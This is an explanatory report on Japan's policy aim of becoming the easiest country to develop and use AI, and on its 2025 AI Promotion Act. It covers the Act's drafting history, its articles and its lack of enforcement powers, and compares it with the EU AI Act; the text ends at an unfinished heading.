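# Japan's aim to be the easiest country in which to develop and use AI, and the AI Promotion Act of 2025

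## Why Japan set out to be the easiest country for AI (2023 to February 2025)

Japan's government wants the country to become 世界で最もAIを開発・活用しやすい国, literally "the country in the world where AI is easiest to develop and use". This aim has guided national AI policy since the winter of 2024–25 and underlies the AI Promotion Act, which the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed in May 2025. Official English translations vary. In an English summary from early 2025, the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy for the prime minister, used "the friendliest country in the world for developing and implementing AI". In the first national AI plan, the Cabinet Office (2026) shortened this to "the most AI-friendly country in the world", and it used the same wording in the second plan in July 2026.

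The Japanese wording is more exact than "friendly" because it names two activities, developing AI and using it. The interim report that prepared the Act, the government's AI Strategy Council and study group's *中間とりまとめ* (2025), explains both. Making AI easy to develop meant public help with computing facilities, good Japanese-language data, electricity, chips and trained people, all of which are scarce in Japan. Making it easy to use meant that a firm could build a service on somebody else's AI and sell it at home or abroad without much trouble. That required compatible international rules, and safety tests and certificates that customers would trust. The same passage says that Japan could reach the aim only by promoting innovation and dealing with risk together.

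### From party slogan to government aim

*Japan's AI Governance Strategy* (CSIS, 2025) dates the country's first strategies for AI innovation to the mid-2010s. The phrase about being the easiest country for AI came later, from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which set up a project team on AI in early 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. Masaki Taira, a member of the lower house, led the team.

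The team's first white paper, the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023), is largely about Japan's lag in AI. Japanese authors accounted for 1.5% of papers at a leading computer-vision conference, compared with 45% for Chinese authors and 21% for American authors. About 21% of Japanese firms had adopted AI, compared with 44% of American firms. The team asked for a new national strategy, a single body to steer it, and more computing power and data. It also wanted the government to study legal regulation in the areas of grave human rights violations, national security, and interference in democratic processes. The team reasoned that because AI products cross borders, Japan would sooner or later lose more than it gained if its rules had nothing in common with those of Europe and America.

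The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) introduced the phrase "AI-friendly" in its *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* (2024), subtitled 世界一AIフレンドリーな国へ, "towards the world's most AI-friendly country". The phrase does not occur in the 30 March 2023 draft of the party's first white paper, although in 2026 the LDP described its whole strategy since spring 2023 as pursued under the banner of an "AI-friendly" society.

Taira then brought the vision into government. By December 2024 he was digital minister, and he credited the party team with the vision in a written statement to the government's AI advisers, according to the Council and study group's *合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), the minutes of their joint meeting. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba closed that meeting with a more restrained version, saying Japan should become the country where AI research, development and deployment are easiest, and told his ministers to prepare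 a bill. The Council and study group's *合同会議 議事要旨* (2025) records that when the advisers met again on 4 February 2025, Taira still spoke of an "AI-friendly" country, while Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for science and technology policy, used the longer wording about developing and using AI. The longer wording became the official one.

### The soft law Japan already had

Hard law consists of legal duties that a state can enforce with orders, fines or other penalties. Soft law consists of guidelines and standards that a government asks firms to follow but cannot punish them for ignoring. Japan had deliberately relied on soft law for AI since 2019. *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024), a paper on possible AI rules from the AI Strategy Team, a group of officials, gives three reasons: legislation lags behind technology, detailed rules of conduct can block innovation, and an ageing country needs AI to make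 up for missing workers. The criminal code and the data protection act applied to AI, but Japan had no law specifically for large or high-risk AI.

The main domestic instrument is the AI Guidelines for Business, which the communications and economy ministries issued in April 2024. The guidelines cover developers, who build AI; providers, who turn it into services; and businesses that use it. All three should respect ten principles: human-centredness, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency, accountability, education and literacy, fair competition, and innovation. The ministries set these goals and leave each firm to work out how to meet them. The law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026) notes that the ministries treat the text as a "living document". They released version 1.2 on 31 March 2026, according to Kitahama Partners' *Newsletter (AI, Blockchain, IoT)* (2026).

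The international counterpart is the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan started in May 2023, after the Hiroshima summit, as chair of the G7 group of rich democracies. Its purpose was to agree common rules for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or computer code). That December the G7 leaders approved a framework with two main parts: guiding principles for everyone involved with AI, and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced systems. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) calls the code the process's flagship document. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida presented the framework to a wider audience in May 2024 (Associated Press, *‘We must also confront the dark side of AI’*, 2024) and launched a Friends Group of supporting countries and regions, which grew from 49 members to 55 by the end of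 the year. In December 2024 the G7 also agreed how developers would report on their own compliance. Japan wrote the Hiroshima commitments into its voluntary domestic guidelines for firms working with advanced AI.

### The binding law Japan nearly proposed

In early 2024 the ruling party, the LDP, seemed ready to go further. *Japan’s ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports* (Sugiyama and Komiya, Reuters) relayed a Nikkei story that the party would propose a law that year, with penalties for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind services such as ChatGPT. Tonomura, Okada and colleagues (2024) soon outlined a "Basic Law for the Promotion of Responsible AI" in *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案*. They were four lawyers and a law professor from the party team's working group. Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute's *Publishing of a working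 draft* (2024) correctly calls the text a private proposal, since it was never a government bill.

Under the draft, the state would designate developers whose models passed some threshold of scale and purpose. A designated developer would take on seven duties, nearly all of them copied from promises that large American companies had made voluntarily to the White House in 2023:

- test the model for safety in high-risk areas, with its own staff and with outsiders
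- share information about risks with other firms and with governments
- invest in security to protect unpublished model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses
- let people know when they are dealing with AI-generated material
- publish what the model can and cannot do
- support research on risks to society

Industry would write the detailed standards. Developers would report regularly to the state or to a body such as Japan's new AI Safety Institute (AISI), and the state would publish its assessment and could demand corrections. After a breach or an incident, officials could require further reports and inspect premises. Fines and criminal penalties would be the last resort, but the proposal did not set the amounts or the threshold itself.

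They argued that Japan needed binding rules to get information about AI models. If an American model caused serious trouble, its developer would answer first to the European and American authorities that have legal powers over it, and the Japanese government would learn less, and later. If a company from a country outside the Hiroshima process offered a powerful model in Japan, the government might know nothing about the model's training data or security and would have no means of finding out.

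By May the officials of the AI Strategy Team were more tentative. They proposed to leave low-risk developers to soft law and to consider whether developers of high-impact models needed a statute as well. If a statute was needed, they favoured "co-regulation", in which a law sets the basic duties and public and private experts work out the details. Their paper leaves open whether a law is necessary, although Hiroki Habuka, a legal scholar writing for CSIS, counts it among those that recommended new regulation (Habuka (2025), in *Japan Shifting AI Strategy*).

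### How the interim report reasoned

In July 2024 the government created a study group on AI rules under its AI Strategy Council. Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, chaired both. The members came from universities, law firms, industry and a consumer body, and they heard from Google, Microsoft, Meta, Japanese companies and the city of Kobe, among others. Tonomura and the law professor Naoto Ikegai sat on the study group, and Okada sat on the Council, so people who had written the February draft helped oversee the decision to abandon it. The advisers published their own draft on 26 December and approved the final text on 4 February 2025.

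They began by listing the existing statutes that applied to fourteen kinds of risk, and cited real police cases involving fake sexual videos, computer viruses written with AI, and money obtained with an AI-generated persona. The only risk for which they found no law was the loss of control over a future human-level AI. But the list does not show that the statutes would do much about the risks. For a person driven to suicide by conversations with an AI, for instance, the only entry is the Basic Act on Suicide Prevention.

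The advisers then compared rules backed by penalties, voluntary guidelines, and a law without penalties. Penalties make rules effective, but they can hold back AI development, and legislators need time to define exactly what to forbid. Guidelines can change quickly and do less damage to innovation, but they depend on goodwill. A law without penalties falls between the two. The advisers thought that writing firms' responsibilities into a statute would have some effect on their conduct, in Japan and abroad, even without penalties.

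The advisers wrote that Japanese companies take compliance very seriously and may hold back from new research and services if a new regulation appears. They argued that the state should therefore respect voluntary efforts and regulate by law only where it cannot expect those efforts to work. Jiji Press (時事通信) also highlighted this point in *AI事業者協力へ法整備 司令塔機能強化、国家戦略も* (2024). Ministries should first use existing sectoral laws, such as those for medical devices or self-driving cars. Any new rule should protect interests that need protection, avoid singling out one technology, and be within a start-up's means.

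This is the weakest step in the reasoning, because fear of breaking the law does not show a willingness to follow guidelines. One member had told the December meeting that Japanese firms hardly knew the OECD's AI principles, which Japan had helped create, and did not seem to follow them when using AI to screen job applicants. In February another member said that the state's duty to protect life, property and rights can outweigh short-term innovation. The report still passed without objection.

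The advisers also doubted that the amount of computation used to train a model was a good basis for deciding whom to regulate. The EU and the United States had set thresholds of 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> operations respectively. But capable models no longer had to be huge, so size might be a poor guide to danger.

Legislation was still needed, mostly for gathering information and coordinating policy. The government needed firms' help to learn how they developed and used AI before it could judge which risks required rules. The advisers therefore wanted a statute to provide for a central policy body and a national strategy, and to give the government a legal basis for asking firms to cooperate with guidelines, surveys and investigations of serious incidents. Foreign firms had to be included because they supplied much of the generative AI that people in Japan used. These proposals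 addressed the concern about information behind the February 2024 draft, but relied on requests instead of inspections and fines.

Habuka attributes the change of course partly to politics, citing the new Trump administration's repeal of Biden's order on AI, Europe's doubts about its own regulation, and the LDP's loss of its majority in October 2024. Trump's election victory and the divided Diet could have influenced the advisers' draft. The repeal came too late to do so, because Trump signed it on 20 January 2025, almost four weeks after the advisers had published the draft, and the secretariat said that later revisions did not change the substance.

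Public comments did not change the government's approach either. It received 4,557 of them in four weeks. Individuals wrote mostly about disinformation and regulation, while companies and associations asked that surveys and certification not go too far. However, the advisers called for new measures if risks exceeded what the existing framework could handle. According to Habuka, Ishiba told the Diet that the government would begin with guidance and could then take stronger steps.

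### The figures behind the case for a law

The government justified the bill with two sets of figures in a one-page Cabinet Office summary, *AI法案 概要* ("Overview of the AI Bill"). One set showed Japan falling behind other countries in AI investment and use. Stanford University's AI Index Report 2024 put private investment in AI in 2023 at about $67.2 billion in the United States, $7.8 billion in China and $3.8 billion in Britain. Japan was twelfth, with $0.7 billion. In a survey by the communications ministry, 9% of individuals in Japan used generative AI, compared with 56% in China and 46% in the United States.

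The other set of figures showed that the public was worried. In a study of about 17,000 people in 17 countries, published by the consultancy KPMG in 2023, only 13% of Japanese respondents thought that existing rules made AI safe to use, the lowest share in any of the countries. Some 77% wanted AI regulated, about the middle of the range.

| Share of respondents | Japan | US | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
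| Individuals using generative AI (ministry, 2023) | 9.1% | 46.3% | 56.3% | 34.6% |
| Individuals who had ever used it (ministry, 2024) | 26.7% | 68.8% | 81.2% | 59.2% |
| Firms using it at work (ministry, 2023) | 46.8% | 84.7% | 84.4% | 72.7% |
| Firms using it at work (ministry, 2024) | 55.2% | 90.6% | 95.8% | 90.3% |
| Existing rules make AI safe to use (KPMG, 2023) | 13% | 30% | 74% | 39% |
| AI needs regulation (KPMG, 2023) | 77% | 67% | 56% | 65% |

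The government combined the two sets of figures to argue that a law addressing risk would reassure people and so help them to use AI. The KPMG figures could equally support binding rules, which the bill did not contain. The link between worry and low use is also uncertain. In a 2023 market survey, the most common conditions that reluctant Japanese users gave for changing their minds, at 22%, included proper monitoring and rules on privacy. But when the ministry asked non-users in 2024 for their reasons, about 40% saw no need for generative AI and 39% did not know how to use it. Fewer than 4% named leaks, security or safety.

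The figures in the bill's outline all describe 2023 or earlier. Newer ones come from the Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026), a set of slides from July. By then, American private investment in AI had reached $285.9 billion, about 24 times China's. In Japan, 26.7% of individuals had ever used generative AI in 2024, up from 9.1%, though part of the rise may come from a change in the question, since "ever used" is a looser test than current use. Microsoft, which estimates use across whole populations, put Japan at 22.5% in the first quarter of 2026. That ranked 48th in the world, behind the United States at 31.3% but ahead of China at 16.4%, and use had grown faster in only two countries. China is far above Japan in the ministry's survey but below it in Microsoft's estimates, so the rankings are less reliable than the upward trend that both sources show for Japan.

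## What the 2025 Act says and what it lets the state do

The cabinet submitted the AI bill to the lower house of the Diet on 28 February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Japan*, an entry in a database of digital regulation. The Diet enacted it on 28 May. The Act was promulgated on 4 June, and the first two of its four chapters took effect that day. The other two, on the national plan and the headquarters, needed some preparation, so the Act came fully into force only on 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office.

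In November 2024 the Cabinet Office presented a draft of the law to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which vets government bills before the cabinet adopts them. The draft already had 28 articles in four chapters and no chapter on penalties, although the names of the plan and the headquarters were still blank. The government's advisers recommended this kind of law in a draft report published in late December, after officials had already drafted it.

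The Cabinet Committee in each house attached a supplementary resolution, a list of requests to the government that carries political weight but no legal force. The lower house committee made 15 requests on 24 April, and the upper house committee made 20 on 27 May. Many supported the bill's existing aims, such as Japanese-language models, investment and education. Both committees also wanted a panel of experts to advise the headquarters, research on AI alignment (making AI systems act in line with human values and aims), and firmer action against sexual deepfakes, especially of children. The upper house committee added concerns about jobs and inequality, and warned against easy staff cuts in the name of efficiency. It also asked the government to consider how data centres affect their neighbours through waste heat and lost sunlight.

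### A basic law modelled on health policy

In Japan, a "basic law" sets principles, assigns responsibilities and creates bodies and procedures for making policy, while other laws contain the detailed rights and duties. White & Case's *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law* classifies the Act as a basic law. Keita Nakayama of Waseda University does the same in *AI技術をめぐる日本の科学技術法政策の動向と本質的課題* (2025), and notes that the state is the subject of most of the Act's articles.

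Japan already had basic laws on science and innovation and on the digital society that partly covered AI. The Cabinet Office told the Bureau in January 2025 that they left gaps. The first dealt only with research and the second only with the use of information, and neither covered national security. Officials wanted a single policy covering every stage from basic research to finished products, because AI moves through them so quickly. They modelled the Act on a 2014 law on health and medical strategy, which sets out principles, basic measures, a national strategy and a headquarters in the same order.

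Article 10 commits the state to whatever legislation and funding its AI policies need. White & Case read this as an opening for more specific AI laws. The Cabinet Office described it as a clause found in many statutes, and the Diet could pass more specific AI laws without it.

### What counts as AI, and the four principles

Article 2 of the Act defines "AI-related technology" in two parts. The first is the technology needed to substitute artificial means for human cognition, inference and judgement. The second is technology for information systems that use the first kind to process an input and produce a result. Officials gave machine learning, deep learning and language processing as examples of the first part. Their examples of the second went well beyond AI models and included chips that speed up training, methods of cleaning data, and watermarks that identify AI-generated material.

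The Bureau asked whether a definition of AI needed to mention output. The Cabinet Office replied that watermarks and guardrails, which block improper output, are essential to proper use. It added that AI is a foundational technology partly because it can produce anything from images to control signals for robots.

Officials mainly had general-purpose AI in mind, but the definition is not limited to it and sets no threshold of size, capability or risk. It covers both a company that trains a large model and a shop that answers customers with a chatbot. This breadth does little harm while the duties are light, but it would make the definition a poor basis for penalties.

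Article 3 adds four principles to those of the older basic laws:

- Japan should keep the ability to develop AI at home and make its AI industry more competitive, because AI matters to the economy and to national security.
- Policy should cover every stage from basic research to everyday use.
- The state must take measures, including measures for transparency, so that people develop and use AI properly.
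- Japan should promote AI through international cooperation and endeavour to lead that cooperation.

An earlier draft simply had Japan playing the leading role. The Bureau objected that this depends on other countries too, and officials inserted "endeavour".

The principle on proper conduct is the Act's starting point for dealing with risk. It mentions crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, and distinguishes wrongful purposes from inappropriate methods. The Cabinet Office's examples of wrongful purposes are a developer who trains a model on virus-writing data to help attackers and a user who clones somebody's voice to commit fraud. Its examples of inappropriate methods are a developer who knowingly trains a model on a pirate site and does nothing to stop it from producing close copies, and a user who types their employer's customer details into a service without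 knowing who will receive them.

Officials cited a 2024 Yomiuri Shimbun poll to support the argument that worry holds back the use of AI. About 80% of people who had used generative AI felt more hope than worry about its spread, while about 70% of those who had not used it felt more worry. But this difference may also arise because people become less worried once they have tried it.

### Who has which duties

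Articles 4 to 8 give everyone in Japan some responsibility for AI, but the verbs differ in strength.

| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The state | Is responsible for making and carrying out AI policy; is to use AI actively in its own offices |
| 5 | Local governments | Are responsible for measures of their own that suit their area |
| 6 | Universities and other research bodies | Endeavour to do research, spread the results and train people; endeavour to cooperate with public measures |
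| 7 | Businesses | Endeavour to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries; must cooperate with public measures |
| 8 | Citizens | Endeavour to understand AI better and take more interest in it; endeavour to cooperate with public measures |

Officials wanted the state to use AI itself so that hesitant people and firms could see practical examples. Article 6 requires national and local governments to respect the independence of university researchers. Article 9 commits the state to strengthening links between all the public and private bodies involved.

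### Measures, plan and headquarters

Most of the basic measures in Articles 11 to 17 are meant to promote AI. The state is to support research from basic science to practical use, open large computing facilities and data sets to researchers and firms, train specialists, and educate the public. Officials thought Japan particularly needed to support basic research because large American companies dominate the field and keep their findings secret. They also hoped Japanese-language data held by the state would help generative models write more natural Japanese.

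Two articles connect the Act with the Hiroshima AI Process. Article 17 commits the state to take an active part in making international norms. Under Article 13, the state is to issue guidelines that follow the purpose of those norms. In November 2024 the Cabinet Office wrote that the state would ask everyone concerned to comply with the guidelines. By January 2025 it described them more mildly, as points to bear in mind and a general direction.

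Article 18 requires an AI Basic Plan, which sets out the government's basic policy and the measures it will take. The AI Strategy Headquarters drafts the plan and the prime minister asks the cabinet to approve it. The plan must then be published without delay. Changes go through the same procedure. The article sets no deadline for the first plan and no timetable for revising it.

Articles 19 to 28 establish the headquarters within the cabinet. The prime minister chairs it, the chief cabinet secretary and a minister for AI strategy are deputies, and every other minister is a member, so it has the same members as the cabinet. It drafts the plan, promotes its implementation, and plans and coordinates other important AI policies. Existing councils on science and digital policy could each handle only part of this work. Officials also thought a statute would make clear which body was in charge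 and what it could ask of others.

Article 25 allows the headquarters only to make requests. It may ask ministries, local governments and public bodies, such as the research institute RIKEN, for documents, opinions and explanations, and it may ask anyone else to cooperate if it finds this "particularly necessary". White & Case read the latter power as a general ability to approach any organisation, whereas the Cabinet Office expected to use it for hearings with outside experts.

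The Cabinet Office provides the staff and described its task as encouraging and coordinating policies that other ministries carry out. The Act therefore creates no regulator with its own inspectors.

### What Articles 7 and 16 mean for a firm

Article 7 covers any business that develops or provides AI products or services, uses AI in its work in some other way, or intends to do any of these. Nakayama points out that this includes developers, providers and users. White & Case finds no distinction between Japanese and foreign firms.

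Article 7 is the only provision under which private parties "must" do something, which is to cooperate with the measures that national and local governments take to promote the development and use of AI. What this involves depends on the measure, which might be a survey, a guideline or an inquiry into an incident. White & Case describe a duty to "comply" with government policies, which is too strong, because the Japanese verb means "cooperate" and the guidelines under Article 13 have no compulsory force.

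In November 2024 the Cabinet Office described the responsibility of businesses only as using AI. By January it had added the duty to cooperate, reasoning that businesses connect research with society. The Bureau asked officials to justify the word "must". They replied on 20 January that AI can contribute to crime, leaks and violations of rights, and that businesses expect to profit from the uses that create these dangers. Businesses could therefore bear a responsibility to help the state keep those uses proper, and the same argument could justify sanctions.

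Article 16 contains the state's main means of responding to harm. The state is to collect information on how people develop and use AI in Japan and abroad, analyse cases in which developing or using AI for wrongful purposes or by inappropriate methods has infringed people's rights, and consider countermeasures. Based on the results, it gives guidance, advice and information to research bodies, businesses and others, and takes "other necessary measures". The Cabinet Office expected this to mean questionnaires, inquiries into particular cases, public warnings, and changes to policies and existing rules. According to a Nikkei headline from the day of enactment, which Nakayama cites, the state has a right to investigate businesses that misuse AI. Officials may investigate, but the Act does not let them compel anyone to answer.

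A company that refuses to answer questions about an incident, or ignores the advice that follows, would breach Article 7, but the Act gives officials no power to fine it, order it to change or withdraw a service, or inspect its premises. They could still gather information from users and other firms, and warn the public. The Act does not mention naming the company, although a warning about a specific service could damage the company's reputation anyway.

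Both committees saw this gap and told the government to study effective measures against businesses that disregard guidance, while protecting trade secrets and avoiding excessive burdens on firms. The lower house committee limited the study to matters that could create serious risks. The upper house committee dropped that condition and added overseas businesses. It also wanted officials to share information with firms routinely to detect accidents early.

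Other laws continue to bind the company whether or not it cooperates. The Cabinet Office's outline presents the Act as an addition to the criminal code and to laws on particular industries. Fraud with a cloned voice is still a crime, and the data protection act still applies to customers' personal data. Sector laws can be much stricter than the AI Promotion Act. Under the Road Transport Vehicle Act, for example, the transport minister sets the conditions for using each automated driving system, and the system must record the information needed to check how it was operating. The AI Promotion Act has no rule on who is liable when an AI product injures somebody. Nakayama considers this a serious omission, because the researcher, the business and the owner might each be responsible.

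### The government's reasons for avoiding compulsion

In their papers for the Bureau, officials defended voluntary guidelines mainly by pointing to international practice. They argued that existing norms do not necessarily require governments to impose binding rules on their citizens, so Japan could respond with voluntary ones.

The Bureau questioned whether the Hiroshima documents counted as "norms". Officials replied that the term would also cover future norms and relevant treaties, such as those on intellectual property. They noted that the Japanese title of the Hiroshima code of conduct contains the word, and that the official commentary on the digital society law uses a similar term for the OECD's AI principles, which the foreign ministry had confirmed are not legally binding. They concluded that "norms" can have a broad meaning in a law that sets out principles and a direction for policy.

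This reasoning shows that voluntary guidelines are compatible with Japan's international commitments, but not that they would change how firms behave. On that question, the government relied on its advisers' view that a statute could influence firms even without penalties.

### The review clause

Supplementary Article 2 requires the government to review how the Act is working, taking account of international trends and other social and economic changes, and to take any measures it finds necessary, but sets no date for the review. The Cabinet Office said the clause was for risks that were not yet apparent when it drafted the bill. It said that if such risks emerged, or seemed likely to, the government would consider what to do, including whether to change the law.

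Both committees were more specific, asking for constant review of the Act, the plan and the guidelines. They wanted the government to consider regulation if a new risk appeared that existing laws and guidelines could not handle, with stricter rules for greater risks. Nakayama sees this risk-based approach in the review clause, but the wording comes from the committees' resolutions. The clause lets the government decide when to review the Act and what kind of change to propose.

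## The Act compared with the EU AI Act, and the criticism of it

The Diet committees wanted stricter rules for greater risks, and the European Union had already written a law on that principle. The EU AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI, puts detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, requires openness about some others, such as chatbots, and leaves most AI alone. It sets separate duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), describes the EU law as mainly product safety regulation, with strict duties that a company must meet before it sells a system.

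### The European law in December 2026

The EU has postponed the largest part of its Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July. It moved the start of the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. The main reasons EU legislators gave were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment procedures the Act needs.

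Other parts already apply. The bans began in February 2025, and on 2 December 2026 the EU added two more, on AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. The new bans cover systems built for the purpose and systems that foreseeably produce such material because the provider has not installed reasonable safeguards. Providers of generative AI must also mark its output as artificial. Those with systems already on sale before August had until 2 December to comply, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

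The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2026. The EU Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the provider of such a model must notify the Commission and take steps to make the model safe and secure, even if it releases the model as open source.

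| | Japan's AI Promotion Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Promote AI while dealing with its risks | Protect health, safety and fundamental rights in a single market |
| Who has duties | Everyone, in general terms; businesses must cooperate with public measures | Providers, deployers (organisations that use AI), importers and distributors |
| Reach abroad | Same treatment for Japanese and foreign firms, without compulsion | Foreign firms that sell AI in the EU or whose systems' output people use there |
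| Banned uses | None | Several, including social scoring and, since December 2026, sexual deepfakes |
| High-risk systems | No such category | Risk management, data checks, documentation and human oversight, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | No specific duties | Documentation and a copyright policy; notification and safety measures for models with systemic risk |
| Supervisors | No regulator; the AI Strategy Headquarters coordinates | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities |
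| Largest fines | None | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned uses; €15 million or 3% for most other breaches |

The EU fine is the higher of the two amounts, or the lower one for small companies, according to the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. The EU Act exempts military and national security systems. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also shows exemptions for people who use AI privately and for much open-source software.

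South Korea's AI Framework Act, in effect since January 2026, falls between the two. It contains no bans, but it requires risk management, explanations and human oversight for "high-impact" AI in fields such as healthcare and energy. It also requires a notice to users of generative AI. The country's science ministry can investigate, order corrections and impose fines, though FPF puts the maximum fine at only 30 million won, about $21,000.

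### Software that ranks job applicants

An example shows the practical difference. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Trained on customers' past hiring decisions, the software has learned to mark down gaps in employment. The software isn't given applicants' sex, but it ranks equally qualified women lower because more of them have taken time off to raise children.

Software that filters applications or evaluates candidates is high-risk under point 4(a) of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*. Under draft Commission guidelines, summarised in DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a system can be high-risk even when a recruiter makes the final decision, if it heavily influences which candidates advance. The Commission's AI Act Service Desk gives the example of a system that ranks jobseekers for an employment agency whose caseworkers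 may rely on it to handle large numbers of applications.

Once the high-risk duties apply, the vendor will have to manage the system's risks, document how it works, and design it so that people can oversee it. The vendor will also have to check the training data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and correct any it finds. It will assess its own compliance, since biometric systems are the only ones in Annex III that can require an outside assessor. A careful vendor would probably find the problem at this stage by comparing the rankings of men and women.

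Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, the employer will also have to put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using high-risk AI. If the employer has reason to think the system endangers people's rights, it must stop using the system and inform the vendor and the authorities. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the software's role and the main elements of the decision. The authorities can demand documents, order the vendor to correct the software or take it off the market, and fine the vendor up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. However, the AI Act gives the applicant no compensation. For that she needs the older European law against sex discrimination, which covers apparently neutral criteria that put women at a particular disadvantage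 without good reason.

In December 2026 that older law is her main protection, because the high-risk duties have not started. If the vendor puts the software on the market before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the software without meeting those duties unless it significantly changes the design, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Recruitment software changes often, so the exemption may not last long.

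In Japan, the vendor needs no test or approval before sale. Under the AI Guidelines for Business, it should be fair, but it breaks no law by ignoring them. If the government learns of the bias, it can study the case and advise the vendor under Article 16. The vendor must cooperate under Article 7, but nobody can use the AI Promotion Act to make the vendor correct the software or stop selling it.

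CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action* explains that Japan deals with AI in personnel decisions through existing labour law, mainly the Equal Employment Opportunity Act, which requires employers to give women and men equal opportunities in recruitment. Labour officials can demand a report from an employer, recommend changes, and publish its name if it ignores them. But that statute applies only to the employer, not to the vendor. Its rule on indirect discrimination covers only criteria concerning physical size or strength, willingness to relocate, and experience of transfers, so a gap in employment falls outside it. The applicant could still sue for damages under the Civil Code, but she would have to find out that software had ranked her and then show how it had disadvantaged her. The data protection and employment security laws restrict what employers may do with her personal information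 but do not require a test for bias.

According to CSIS, failing to follow a required process can be enough for enforcement in the EU, whereas enforcement in Japan depends on whether harm has occurred. The Japanese approach works for road accidents, which people notice, but less well for hiring software, because each applicant sees only her own rejection. The problem grows if many employers buy the same product. *生成AIと法律実務* (2024), a lecture in the magazine of the Daini Tokyo Bar Association, describes the same danger in lending. If a few AI systems come to dominate the market, every bank may refuse the same kind of person, who ends up in a "virtual slum".

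### The case for the Japanese design

CSIS, like the government and its advisers, argues first that existing laws already cover most harms. It adds that Japan has revised old laws that stood in the way of AI. By the end of May 2025, the government had changed 7,983 of 8,162 provisions that required, for example, a person to inspect something by eye or be present on site.

This revision allows AI to replace the inspector, but CSIS acknowledges that it does not specify how good the AI must be or who is liable if it fails. CSIS expects this lack of rules to make it hard for firms to use AI for such work until the government settles both questions.

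The second argument is that voluntary rules can change quickly, and Europe's experience partly supports it. The EU had to amend its Act before the main duties had begun. It also moved machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk requirements and into the existing machinery law, and allowed other sector laws to replace overlapping duties. Both changes bring the EU a little closer to Japan's approach. But the same amendment also banned sexual deepfakes, which shows that legislators can respond to a new harm with binding rules too.

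Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, had asked for limited AI regulation well before the Japanese bill. *欧州AI規制法案に対する意見* (2021), its comment on the first draft of the EU Act, warned that vague definitions of banned and high-risk AI could discourage investment in Europe, and asked legislators to limit any new rules to the minimum necessary.

Researchers at Tsinghua University and the University of Tokyo make a different argument in a review that KeAi Publishing's *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it* (2026) summarises. One of them, Hiromi Yokoyama, says Japan's problem is urgent because of what the country loses by not using AI. It lacks workers in nursing, farming, construction and logistics, and the engineers who maintain its old computer systems are close to retirement. If AI can do some of this work, delaying its use also harms people, although they are harder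 to identify than a rejected job applicant. The argument justifies spending on computers and training, but it justifies light rules only if stricter ones would slow adoption.

### Enforcement and remedies

The most common criticism of the Act is that nobody can enforce it. In *日本のAI法制*, One Asia Lawyers Group (2026) still warns companies not to assume that they don't need to do anything, because official guidelines fill in what the Act leaves out.

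Supporters reply that Japanese companies often follow advice they could legally ignore. The researchers in KeAi's summary cite companies' concern for their reputations and a long tradition of administrative guidance, in which ministries steer companies by recommendation. FPF adds that Japanese media expect the government to be able to name companies responsible for serious violations, which could be a powerful deterrent. The EU's AI Office will also publish names, together with its orders and fines.

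Guidance probably works best on companies that deal with Japanese ministries over many years. It is less certain to work on the American and Chinese companies that supply much of the AI people use in Japan. In a submission to a government panel in April 2026, book, magazine and digital publishers asked the state to press foreign providers of popular services as strongly as domestic ones and to create a mechanism for doing so.

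Guidance also does not compensate people harmed by AI. *企業のAI導入・利用に必要な人権の視点* (Daiwa Institute of Research, 2026) names job seekers and consumers among the people whose rights companies can harm by misusing AI. The Act gives them no right to an explanation, a complaint procedure or damages. The EU Act does not provide damages either, but its documentation and explanation duties would give a claimant evidence for a case under other laws. Japan's Act has no equivalent duties.

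KeAi Publishing also reports the researchers' warning that voluntary compliance offers weak protection against rare but severe events. A company may behave well for years because doing so requires little sacrifice, but that record is weak evidence of what it would do when the stakes are high. The researchers also worry that a law devoted to promoting AI could make it harder to add regulation later. The government's November 2026 proposal for penalties suggests that this obstacle can be overcome.

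### A public that wants rules

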